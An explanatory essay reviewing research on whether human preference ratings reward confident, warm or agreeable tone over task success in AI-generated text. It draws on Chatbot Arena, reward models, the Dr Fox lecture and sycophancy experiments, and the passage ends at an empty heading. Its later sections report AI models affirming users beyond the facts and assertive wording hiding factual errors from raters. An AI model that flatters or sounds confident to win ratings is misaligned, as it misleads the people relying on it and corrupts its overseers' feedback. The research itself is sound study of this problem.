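# Do human preference ratings reward persuasive tone over task success in AI-generated text?

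## What preference ratings measure and what success means

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words come next. The companies and researchers who build these models improve and compare them largely through preference ratings, in which a person reads two texts written for the same request and reports which is better, or gives one text a score. A rating records that person's judgement of the text. Success means that the text does its job, such as correcting a false belief, bringing in a donation or getting a better price, and the rater usually can't find out whether it did. The rater can always tell how the text sounds, so ratings may reward pleasant writing over writing that works.

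Tone here means how a text sounds (warm, confident, polite, agreeable) rather than what it claims or offers. Tone, length and formatting make up style. Task success means that the text achieved its purpose, on a measure that does not depend on whether anyone liked it.

### How raters compare two texts

The best-known public source of preference ratings is the website Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced it, promised to release a dataset of 100,000 votes, and a year later *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the site had collected over 3 million. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe the voting process in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site shows two answers side by side from unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one of four options: A is better, B is better, tie,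 or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. Hiding the names until then keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote, but tone can still influence it, and the vote doesn't record the visitor's reason.

Companies also pay people to compare texts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built to follow instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so this is an efficient way to collect comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That is decent evidence of a shared standard, but the standard could be a common taste for polite, assured prose.

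Instructions change the standard that annotators apply. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reprints the instructions for a blind test of 450 comparisons, in which annotators were to "evaluate the content of the response rather than its presentation". The annotators read raw Markdown, with symbols in place of finished headings and bold type. This probably reduced the effect of formatting, but it does little to reduce the effect of tone, which comes from the wording.

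Scores for single texts are less stable than comparisons. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. Votes for "both are bad" made up 17.1% of the sample on average, but their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and the rise also appeared within individual voters. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. They suggest that voters reject both answers when the better one falls below a private threshold, and that this threshold rose as people got used to better AI, so "acceptable" meant a higher standard in 2024 than in 2023. Comparisons stayed stable, but they only rank the texts, so one text can win even when both fail.

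### Who does the rating

Suppose a tenant asks a model to write a letter demanding the return of a deposit. The tenant is the principal, the person the AI writes for. The landlord is the recipient, the person the letter has to persuade. A contractor who reads two drafts and picks one is a third-party rater, who neither receives the letter nor bears the consequences.

InstructGPT's contractors rated responses to prompts other people had written, so they had to infer what each prompt's author wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these inferences could differ from what the author meant. For a while, the team also asked contractors to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but it dropped the question because answering required too much speculation about how the text would be used. Judging task success requires similar speculation, because a contractor who rates a letter to a landlord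 never sees how the landlord responds.

An Arena voter has a more direct stake in the result. Someone who asks a factual question receives the answer, and someone who asks for the deposit letter is the tenant on whose behalf it is written. But the tenant votes before sending the letter, so the rating is still a prediction of whether it will work.

### What the ratings are for

Most uses of pairwise ratings rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each text has a hidden score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. In the form that *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives:

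P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If two texts have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A text that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100, because the formula uses only the difference. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a text is good in absolute terms.

A reward model is trained on preference ratings to predict how highly people would rate a text. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a language model by replacing the final layer, which picks words, with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusted the network to make −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) small on average across the comparisons, which pushes the preferred text's score above the other's. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by the contractors whose ratings they were trained on, and 69.6% of choices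 by other contractors. A reward model can thus learn preferences that carry over to new raters, but these figures don't show which qualities the raters preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the score as a proxy for whatever aspects of a response the annotators were using, so the score would reflect tone if they were using tone.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an AI model answers a prompt, a reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. No person rates the answers at this stage. Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained this way, to those of its predecessor GPT-3 85% of the time. InstructGPT models also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) in tasks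 where the answer had to come from a supplied text. This suggests that ratings capture more than tone, but the evidence is weak because InstructGPT also learned from example answers that contractors wrote by hand.

Rankings use the same formula with one score per AI model instead of one per text. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), a tie in Arena votes counts as half a win for each side, and a gap of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-scored model. The paper's analysis leaves out "both are bad" votes, the only votes that directly record failure. Leaderboards can also apply style control, a statistical adjustment that removes the estimated effect of style from the scores.

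### Three kinds of success

For some requests, success means a correct answer, such as the right sum or a summary that matches its source. These requests are easy to score but fairly rare. Ouyang and colleagues put classification and question answering at about 18% of their customers' requests, and open-ended writing and brainstorming at about 57%.

A text can also succeed by changing what its recipient believes or does. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experiments, treats a measured shift in belief, attitude or behaviour as the primary outcome, and ratings of how convincing a message seems as a proxy. In one experiment it describes, by Goldstein and colleagues, 43.5% of people who read a propaganda article written by GPT-3 agreed with its thesis, compared with 24.4% of people who had read nothing. The article succeeded by this measure,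 whether or not its thesis was true. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) counts both open argument and covert manipulation as persuasion, as long as the influence works through the person's own thinking and the person could in principle resist it.

Correct information can also fail to help the person who receives it. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, cites a study by Bean and colleagues of how well language models handle health queries. The models did well when the researchers gave them a medical scenario directly, or when another language model played the patient. They did much worse with human users, who often describe their problems in a confused way.

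Finally, success can mean the principal's gain, such as a returned deposit, a refund or a better price. Noels and colleagues report an analysis by Shin and colleagues, which found that consumer complaints probably written with a language model's help won relief about 10 percentage points more often than other complaints. The principal's gain can differ from persuasion, since a landlord may return a deposit while still believing that he owes nothing, or may accept the tenant's argument and still not pay. In a negotiation, the principal's gain may be the recipient's direct loss, so the two have opposite interests in whether the text works, and a rating from one is a poor substitute for a rating from the other.

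### Two claims about tone

To see what a preference for tone would do to ratings, split the score in the Bradley–Terry formula into two parts:

r = b_s × success + b_t × tone

Success is 1 if the text achieved its purpose and 0 if it failed. Tone is 1 if the text sounds good and 0 if it is plain. The weights b_s and b_t are how much raters care about success and tone. This example uses b_s = 0.8 and b_t = 1.2, which are illustrative values, not estimates from data. If two deposit letters both succeed but only one has the good tone, their scores differ by 1.2, and the probability that a rater prefers the one with the good tone is σ(1.2) = 1 / (1 + 0.301) = 0.77. If the letter with the good tone fails and the plain one succeeds, the difference is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability is σ(0.4) = 0.60.

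| Text A | Text B | r_A − r_B | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tone | Plain, same outcome | 1.2 | 77% |
| Succeeds | Fails, same tone | 0.8 | 69% |
| Good tone, succeeds | Plain, fails | 2.0 | 88% |
| Good tone, fails | Plain, succeeds | 0.4 | 60% |

These raters do care about success, since they choose the working letter 69% of the time when the two sound alike. But more often than not, they would still pick the courteous letter that costs the tenant money. On Arena's scale, good tone would be worth about 208 points to them and success about 139.

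The weaker claim is that tone raises ratings when success is equal, which in the formula means that b_t is above zero. This is to be expected and need not be a fault, since it is sensible to choose the more civil of two letters that both recover the deposit. The stronger claim is that good tone can outweigh failure. This happens when the tone gap multiplied by b_t exceeds the success gap multiplied by b_s, so the size of the tone gap matters as much as the weights. With the numbers above, two thirds of the full tone gap is enough to bring a failing text level with a successful one. An experiment that compares a gracious text with a curt one will therefore show the effect more easily than one that compares two ordinary drafts, but it may overstate how often the effect arises in practice.

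Ratings alone cannot establish the stronger claim. Suppose raters pick the warmer of two letters 60% of the time and nobody knows how the letters fared. Perhaps the warm letters failed, the plain ones succeeded, and b_t is 1.2, as in the table. But if the two letters always did equally well, a mild preference for warmth, with b_t at 0.4, would also produce the 60%. Raters who ignore tone can produce the same result if the warm letter succeeded where the plain one failed in a little over half of the pairs and did equally well in the rest. Deciding between these explanations requires pairs in which the better-sounding text is known to have done worse, along with ratings of those texts.

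Courtesy may be the reason the landlord pays, a possibility the formula hides by treating success and tone as separate. A rater who favours the courteous draft could then be making a reasonable guess about what will work, and only the outcomes can show whether the guess was good.

Measuring outcomes takes more work than collecting ratings, though. A rating takes one reader a few minutes. In the propaganda experiment, agreement rose by about 19 points, so the article made no difference to most readers. Estimating an effect of that kind for each of two competing texts takes many readers and a control group. Reiter finds very little work in the field that measures real-world impact. The public Arena log that Chen and colleagues used does not include the prompts and answers, or what voters later did with them.

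In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) scored both user satisfaction and task success on the same runs of AI agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. Among 646 runs in which the agent fully completed a task that a user had requested in their own words, the user gave the top satisfaction rating in 62.7% and a middling or low one in 25.9%. In another run, the agent stopped before sending a job offer, as a cautious user had wanted, and the user gave it full marks while the automatic checker failed it. The checker seems to have been wrong in that case, since success has to mean doing what the user wanted. The study did not test the stronger claim about tone, because Li and colleagues did not vary the agents' tone. Their users were also a language model playing 44 invented people, the sort of stand-in that made the health assistants look better than they were.

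## Confident wording and raters who cannot check the answer

Raters who can't check an answer can still judge it by how confident it sounds. This is often sensible, because people who know a subject usually speak about it more confidently than people who are guessing, and confidence is easy to notice. But sounding confident takes no effort, so it is a good clue only when speakers lose something by being wrong. A lawyer who wrongly promises a tenant that the deposit will be returned may lose a client, whereas a language model in a blind comparison doesn't face that risk because the rater votes before any error is discovered.

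### The confidence heuristic

In psychology, the confidence heuristic is the habit of taking confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone tested it in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, who each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, so stocks given a 70% chance of rising would rise about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme forecasts. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, even though that adviser was the worse forecaster. Two of the experiments showed that the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed. The effect isn't purely one of tone, because a 90% forecast makes a different claim from a 70% forecast.

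Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. That difference disappeared when the situation was highly certain.

People can also learn to discount a confident adviser if they find out when the adviser was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot that argued either always for the correct answer or always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones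 and colleagues treat the two chatbots as equally persuasive. Reliance generally started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes. People giving preference ratings rarely get such feedback.

### The Dr Fox lecture

The best-known demonstration that delivery can earn good ratings comes from education research. In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly tested whether an impressive enough lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something, even if the content was meaningless (hypothesis reprinted in Knight, 1977, *The Dr. Fox Effect*). The researchers hired an actor to give a lecture titled "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". According to the magazine Significance, they introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, a pupil of the mathematician John von Neumann, though he knew nothing about the subject. The psychiatrists and psychologists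 in the room asked him questions, seemed satisfied with his replies and gave him excellent marks. A forum post, *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, lists three audiences of 11, 11 and 33 professionals, who filled in an eight-question evaluation.

The experiment is weaker than its reputation suggests. Walker points out that nobody asked the audience whether they had understood the lecture. Over 90% said on the form that it had stimulated their thinking, which could be true of a lecture that taught them nothing. All three audiences also got the same lecture, so there was no dull or substantial version to compare it with. Peer and Babad, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, repeated the study with the original video and concluded that they could rule out the original explanation, "educational seduction".

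A follow-up experiment had a better design. According to its abstract, which Discover reprinted, 207 students watched lectures that varied in both content and "seductiveness", then rated the lecture and took a 26-item test. Students learned more from lectures with more content and from seductive ones, so the higher ratings for seductive lectures were partly deserved. But the ratings reflected differences in content only when the delivery was unseductive. In the formula from the previous section, good tone adds a fixed amount to a score and leaves the effect of success unchanged. The distortion here seems worse, because seductive delivery stopped the ratings from tracking content at all.

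### Assertive AI text and factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether wording alone can sway raters of AI text. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They instructed the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and gave no such instruction for a baseline set. The raters never saw these instructions. One group of crowd workers marked errors in the texts, while another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers also checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

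| Instruction to the model | Texts with factual errors, per crowd | Texts with factual errors, per researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative, persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd ranked the three groups by accuracy in the reverse of the correct order. By the researchers' count, the assertive texts contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but crowd workers reported errors in them less than a third as often. These figures exclude refusals. The cautious texts were more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but that doesn't explain why the crowd thought they were less accurate. The researchers knew what they were testing, which may have biased their count, but only a very large bias would reverse the pattern.

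The quality scores are harder to interpret. They had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, and the cautious texts scored worst, but the instruction to sound uncertain changed more than the tone. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one cautious model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater who marks that answer down is responding to its failure to give the recipe. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertiveness makes texts seem better or quality makes them seem more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Because the models differed in other ways too, Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that training on ratings adds assertiveness.

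In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained smaller open models to imitate ChatGPT, using a large collection of its answers. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes did worse. One answered a technical question in the same layout as ChatGPT, an overview followed by a list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

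Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the copies had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and that crowd workers without expertise or much time could miss the errors. This is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of style. The standard tests used different questions from the ones the crowd saw, and the copies had become much better at following instructions, which is a good reason to rate them highly. Hosking and colleagues' error counts are better evidence because they compare the crowd's judgement of factual accuracy with someone else's.

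### Later experiments on hedging and length

The models in those two studies are now outdated. Later experiments with newer models and tighter controls mostly confirm that people miss errors in confident text, but they give less support to the idea that confident wording directly raises ratings.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct, using only the explanation that came with it. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants gave a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers did so 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained information about likely errors that the explanations left out.

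In a second round, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the models' explanations and whether the wording was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People believed an answer more when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer. The extra length didn't help them tell correct answers from wrong ones, as they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. Matching the wording to the model's internal probability helped people estimate more accurately how likely an answer was to be correct, but it didn't make them better at answering the multiple-choice questions.

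Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, isolated tone more cleanly by changing only a few words. They showed each of 800 crowd workers one moral scenario with a picture, a model's verdict and the model's step-by-step reasoning. Many of the explanations contained a deliberate error, and the researchers randomly assigned each explanation hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that") wording. Workers reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral and 40.5% with confident. These averages seem to include explanations with no planted error, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

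Confident wording had no detectable effect on the ratings in that study. Average agreement with the verdict, on a scale of 1 to 7, was 3.70 for hedged wording and 3.78 for confident wording. Average trust was 2.56 for hedged wording and 2.70 for confident wording. But among workers who saw flawed reasoning, those who missed the error reported much more trust than those who caught it (3.12 against 1.99). This suggests that confident wording could raise ratings indirectly by making mistakes harder to notice, though the effect was too small here to show up in the averages.

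The relevant contrast may be between hedged text and text that doesn't mention confidence at all. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual participants difficult geography questions and the opening words of a model's reply. Participants chose between relying on the reply and looking up the answer. They relied less on hedged replies, and Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on replies with no marker of confidence even more than on emphatic ones. Omitting hedges is therefore enough to gain trust, without any emphatic wording. The same participants were more likely to ignore expressions of uncertainty in Japanese, where speakers hedge routinely, than in English.

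Hedging can reduce people's acceptance of wrong answers more than their acceptance of correct ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), when the researchers hedged only an AI partner's wrong turns, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct turns fell from 79% to 74%, which was not a significant change. But the researchers needed to know which turns were wrong. When they placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, 13 of 42 were on correct turns and none of the differences in acceptance was significant. A developer who adds hedges in practice is closer to the second situation, and may get lower ratings without much improving people's judgement.

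Most of these experiments measured belief, reliance or error detection. None of them had people choose between a hedged and an unhedged version of the same answer, which is the comparison a preference rating would record. The evidence that people prefer confident wording is therefore weaker than the evidence that it hides errors.

### When raters see success only some of the time

Concealed errors are enough to distort ratings, even if raters care twice as much about success as about tone. Suppose success has a weight of 2 and tone a weight of 1 in the formula from the previous section. Text A is plain and succeeds, and text B has a good tone and fails. Raters who could see the outcome would prefer A with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.73.

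Now suppose they can see it in only 40% of comparisons. In the other 60%, the two texts look equally successful and only tone separates them, so the probability of preferring A is σ(0 − 1) = 0.27. Overall:

P(A preferred) = 0.4 × 0.73 + 0.6 × 0.27 = 0.45

| Comparisons in which raters can see success | Plain, successful text wins |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27% |
| 40% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 100% | 73% |

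The failing text wins 55% of the time, although every rater considers success twice as important as tone. Adding more raters of the same kind would only measure that rate more precisely. Making them care more about success would help a little. If they always chose the successful text when they could identify it, the plain text's win rate would rise from 45% to only 56%, because raters can't see the outcome in 60% of comparisons.

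These raters care more about success than tone, but an analyst who had only their ratings would conclude the opposite, because the raters cannot always tell which text succeeded. When two texts have the same tone, the raters choose the successful one 88% of the time if they see the difference and choose at random if they don't, so it wins 65% of the time overall. In the formula, a 65% win rate corresponds to a weight of about 0.63 for success. Tone is always visible, so its weight would still appear to be 1.

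The example assumes that tone matters no more when the outcome is hidden, which is generous to the raters. Under the confidence heuristic, they would treat a confident tone as a clue to the missing information. If that doubled the weight of tone in the 60% of comparisons where they can't see success, the plain text would win only 36% of the time.

The 40% is invented. The real figure will depend on the task and could easily be low. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation.

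### Experts, more time and checkable tasks

If the problem is that raters lack information, better-informed raters should reduce it. Hosking and colleagues' checks support this. In ordinary and assertive texts, they found several times as many factual errors as the crowd did. Experts also apply stricter standards to softer qualities such as empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with trained experts. Typical agreement between the two groups was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the crowd gave consistently higher scores.

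Expertise probably helps only within its own subject. Dr Fox's listeners were highly educated, but not in game theory. Practice at evaluating AI text doesn't reliably make up for not knowing the subject. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged AI answers over three rounds and tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. They became more analytical by the third round but still misread answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who used a chatbot to search for information. When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to find the right answer if they understood chatbots better, and less likely if they trusted the chatbot more.

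The evidence for giving raters more time is mixed. Hosking and colleagues told their crowd workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but paid £0.60 for each pair of texts. At the median rate of a little over £13 an hour, that allows under three minutes to check two texts for several kinds of error. More time might well have helped them. But Park and colleagues found that detection rates stayed about the same when they excluded people who had answered quickly, which suggests that slower readers don't necessarily read more critically. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of crowdsourced fact-checking, cites research in which adequate time reduced one bias and research in which overthinking worsened another. Its evidence on training is more favourable, as training made assessors more accurate.

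In Hosking and colleagues' study, quality scores tracked errors more closely when raters had first gone through a list of possible errors. But a checklist doesn't make people judge each item separately. When the researchers swapped in responses that a model had written for different prompts, raters correctly marked them as irrelevant. They also marked them as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their general impression of a response seems to have influenced how they rated its details.

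The best evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. Feedback allowed Jones and colleagues' participants to stop following a chatbot that was always wrong. Errors are also easier to detect when they are visible on the page. Park and colleagues' workers reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves, but in only 39% of those that left out an essential step. Confident wording reduced detection most for these omissions, which readers have to infer.

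Raters can also ignore some superficial cues. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) attached markers, such as an appeal to authority or to popular opinion, to identical answers. Human quality scores changed by no more than 0.3 points, while a language model judge's scores fell by 0.57 to 1.56 points on the same kinds of marker. This counts against the view that any sign of authority will sway a human rater, although a marker attached to an answer is easier to ignore than a confident tone throughout the text.

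Persuasion and negotiation are hard to turn into checkable tasks. Given an hour, a housing lawyer could tell whether a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit states the law correctly, but not whether the landlord will pay.

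## Warm and agreeable wording

Warm wording is friendly and caring, while agreement means telling users that they are right. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. "I'm sorry, this must be stressful, but your landlord can deduct the cost of the broken window" is warm, but it disagrees with a tenant who wants the whole deposit back. Agreement can also be cool and formal. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model excused the user without sounding friendly, replying, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

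Agreement is partly a matter of content, since a claim like "you did nothing wrong" can be false. Sycophancy means agreeing or flattering more than the facts warrant, so a reply can be warm without being sycophantic.

Confusing warmth with agreement can make raters seem to care about warmth when they don't. Suppose that agreement adds 1 to a reply's score in the Bradley–Terry formula and warmth adds nothing, and that warm replies agree with the user 80% of the time and plain ones 40%. In 48% of pairs, only the warm reply agrees, and it wins 73% of those. In 8%, only the plain reply agrees, and the warm one wins 27% of those. Each wins half of the remaining pairs. Overall, the warm reply wins 59% of the time because it agrees more often.

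### Experiments on agreement

The main evidence on agreement comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (Science, 2026). They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that took a clear position. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models did this 48% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models affirmed the poster in 51% of them. For 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the figure was 47%.

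Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how agreement affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the forum. They read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or shared the forum's view that they were in the wrong, but they did not know how the forum had voted. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that was either affirming or critical. The table gives the estimated effect of an affirming reply, in points on a 1 to 7 scale.

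| Experiment | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone also varied | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, stated author also varied | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

In relative terms, participants' conviction that they were right rose by 25–62%, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict fell by 10–28%. Quality ratings rose by about 9–15%. Participants also trusted the affirming model more and were more inclined to use it again. In an exploratory analysis of what they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received affirming replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

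In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also separated agreement from warmth by testing affirming and critical replies in both a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on quality ratings, conviction or willingness to repair the conflict. Its only significant effect was on trust in the model's integrity, which agreement raised less when the reply was warm. The experiment could have missed a small effect of warmth on ratings, because it measured the effect of agreement on quality only to within about a third of a point, but agreement clearly mattered more.

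The stronger claim about tone requires evidence that raters preferred a text known to have done worse, and these experiments come close to providing it. In the imagined disputes, the affirming reply contradicted the forum's verdict, made people less willing to put things right, and still got higher ratings. But the raters rewarded the reply's claims about them, and its tone made no clear difference. The forum's verdict is also a weaker standard than a factual answer. In the live chats, participants described private conflicts on which no forum had voted, so some of them may have been right not to apologize.

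Cheng and colleagues also compared approving replies only with disapproving ones, because they found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. The higher ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for praise. Each participant rated only one reply. Someone who saw both might notice that the approving one was less likely to consider the other person's side, or might enjoy it more by contrast.

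In a letter to Science, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baselines that Cheng and colleagues had compared AI models with. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's argument that highly rated comments and expert responses may not reflect ordinary social life, where people also flatter one another. Meng also warned that less sycophantic models might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues concede that no single baseline fits, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute, and the result also held against a second baseline of crowd workers' judgements. Meng's objection matters for the claim that models agree more than people do, but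 it doesn't affect the experiments, which randomly assigned people to sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies.

Agreement may be more persuasive without warmth, since readers may find it easier to discount praise from a gushing assistant than the same verdict in academic prose. Participants often described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in the second experiment agreement had more influence on those who thought the adviser was objective. However, the experiment that varied tone did not find that agreement without warmth moved people's judgements further.

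### Training a model to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature after a 2025 preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how warmth affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, instructing it to preserve each reply's meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

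All five models became less accurate. The error rate rose by 4.9 percentage points on trivia questions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medical questions. The average increase was 7.4 points, compared with original error rates of 4% to 35% across tasks. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase on any of these tasks. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

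Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. To test whether retraining of any kind damaged the models, they trained three models on cold, concise rewrites of the same replies. Error rates changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm replies were shorter (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, could also increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

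The controls don't fully separate warmth from agreement, because the warmth training included "validating language" along with empathy, informality and words such as "we". A model that learns to validate feelings may also validate beliefs. But errors also rose on trivia and medical questions where the user had stated no belief, so agreement can't be the whole explanation.

Ibrahim and colleagues show that warmth can reduce task success. The case against preference ratings also requires evidence that people prefer the warm models' answers, which their experiment didn't measure. Read alongside the Science experiments, their result suggests that warmth training could raise ratings indirectly, by making a model agree more. A developer who saw ratings go up after such training might wrongly credit the friendlier tone. Ibrahim and colleagues link their result to OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o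 update that had made the model more sycophantic.

### Preference data that point the other way

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, found that preferred answers in large collections of ratings were less warm than rejected ones, which suggests that raters don't generally reward warmth. All three also worked on the *Science* experiments.

They measured tone with GPT-2, an early language model, by comparing how probable it finds a text after different introductions:

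warmth = log [ P(text after "The friend said") / P(text after "The stranger said") ]

The full measure averages over several speakers, with "lover", "mentor" and "idol" on the warm side and "enemy", "examiner" and "dictator" on the cold side. A positive score means the text is more typical of a warm speaker. A similar score for human-likeness compares "he said" and "she said" with "it said". Ibrahim and colleagues used the same warmth measure to track their retrained models.

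Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky applied these measures to more than 400,000 examples from five preference datasets, including one from Chatbot Arena and another, PRISM, from about 1,500 participants in 75 countries. Preferred answers were on average less human-like, less warm and more socially distant than rejected answers to the same prompts. The differences were small. The largest gap in human-likeness was in PRISM, where preferred answers were 4% less human-like. Age, gender, race and familiarity with AI didn't explain the preference.

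This is strong evidence against a general preference for warm AI text, but it doesn't show that raters dislike warmth. The two answers in each pair usually came from different models and differed in much more than tone. In one pair, a user asked how to make some code asynchronous. The rejected answer began "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred one went straight to a list of methods. A rater with no opinion about friendliness would choose the list. The measure also covers only the first 300 characters of an answer, where pleasantries usually appear. One of the five datasets, UltraFeedback, contains an AI model's ratings rather than people's.

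In a more direct test, the researchers trained a Llama model on 500 pairs in which the preferred answer was also the less human-like one. Annotators then compared the trained model's answers with the original's on 500 prompts where the trained model's answer was noticeably less human-like. By majority vote, they preferred the trained model on 40% of prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that was not significant. Among prompts with a winner, the trained model won 53%.

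The average preference was near zero, and the annotators' comments suggest that this was because opposing tastes cancelled out. Some found the new answers "less wordy" and more informative, and one objected to an AI implying that it was sorry, on the grounds that it feels nothing. Others preferred the original answers because they were "friendly" or "personable".

### Politeness and empathy from AI

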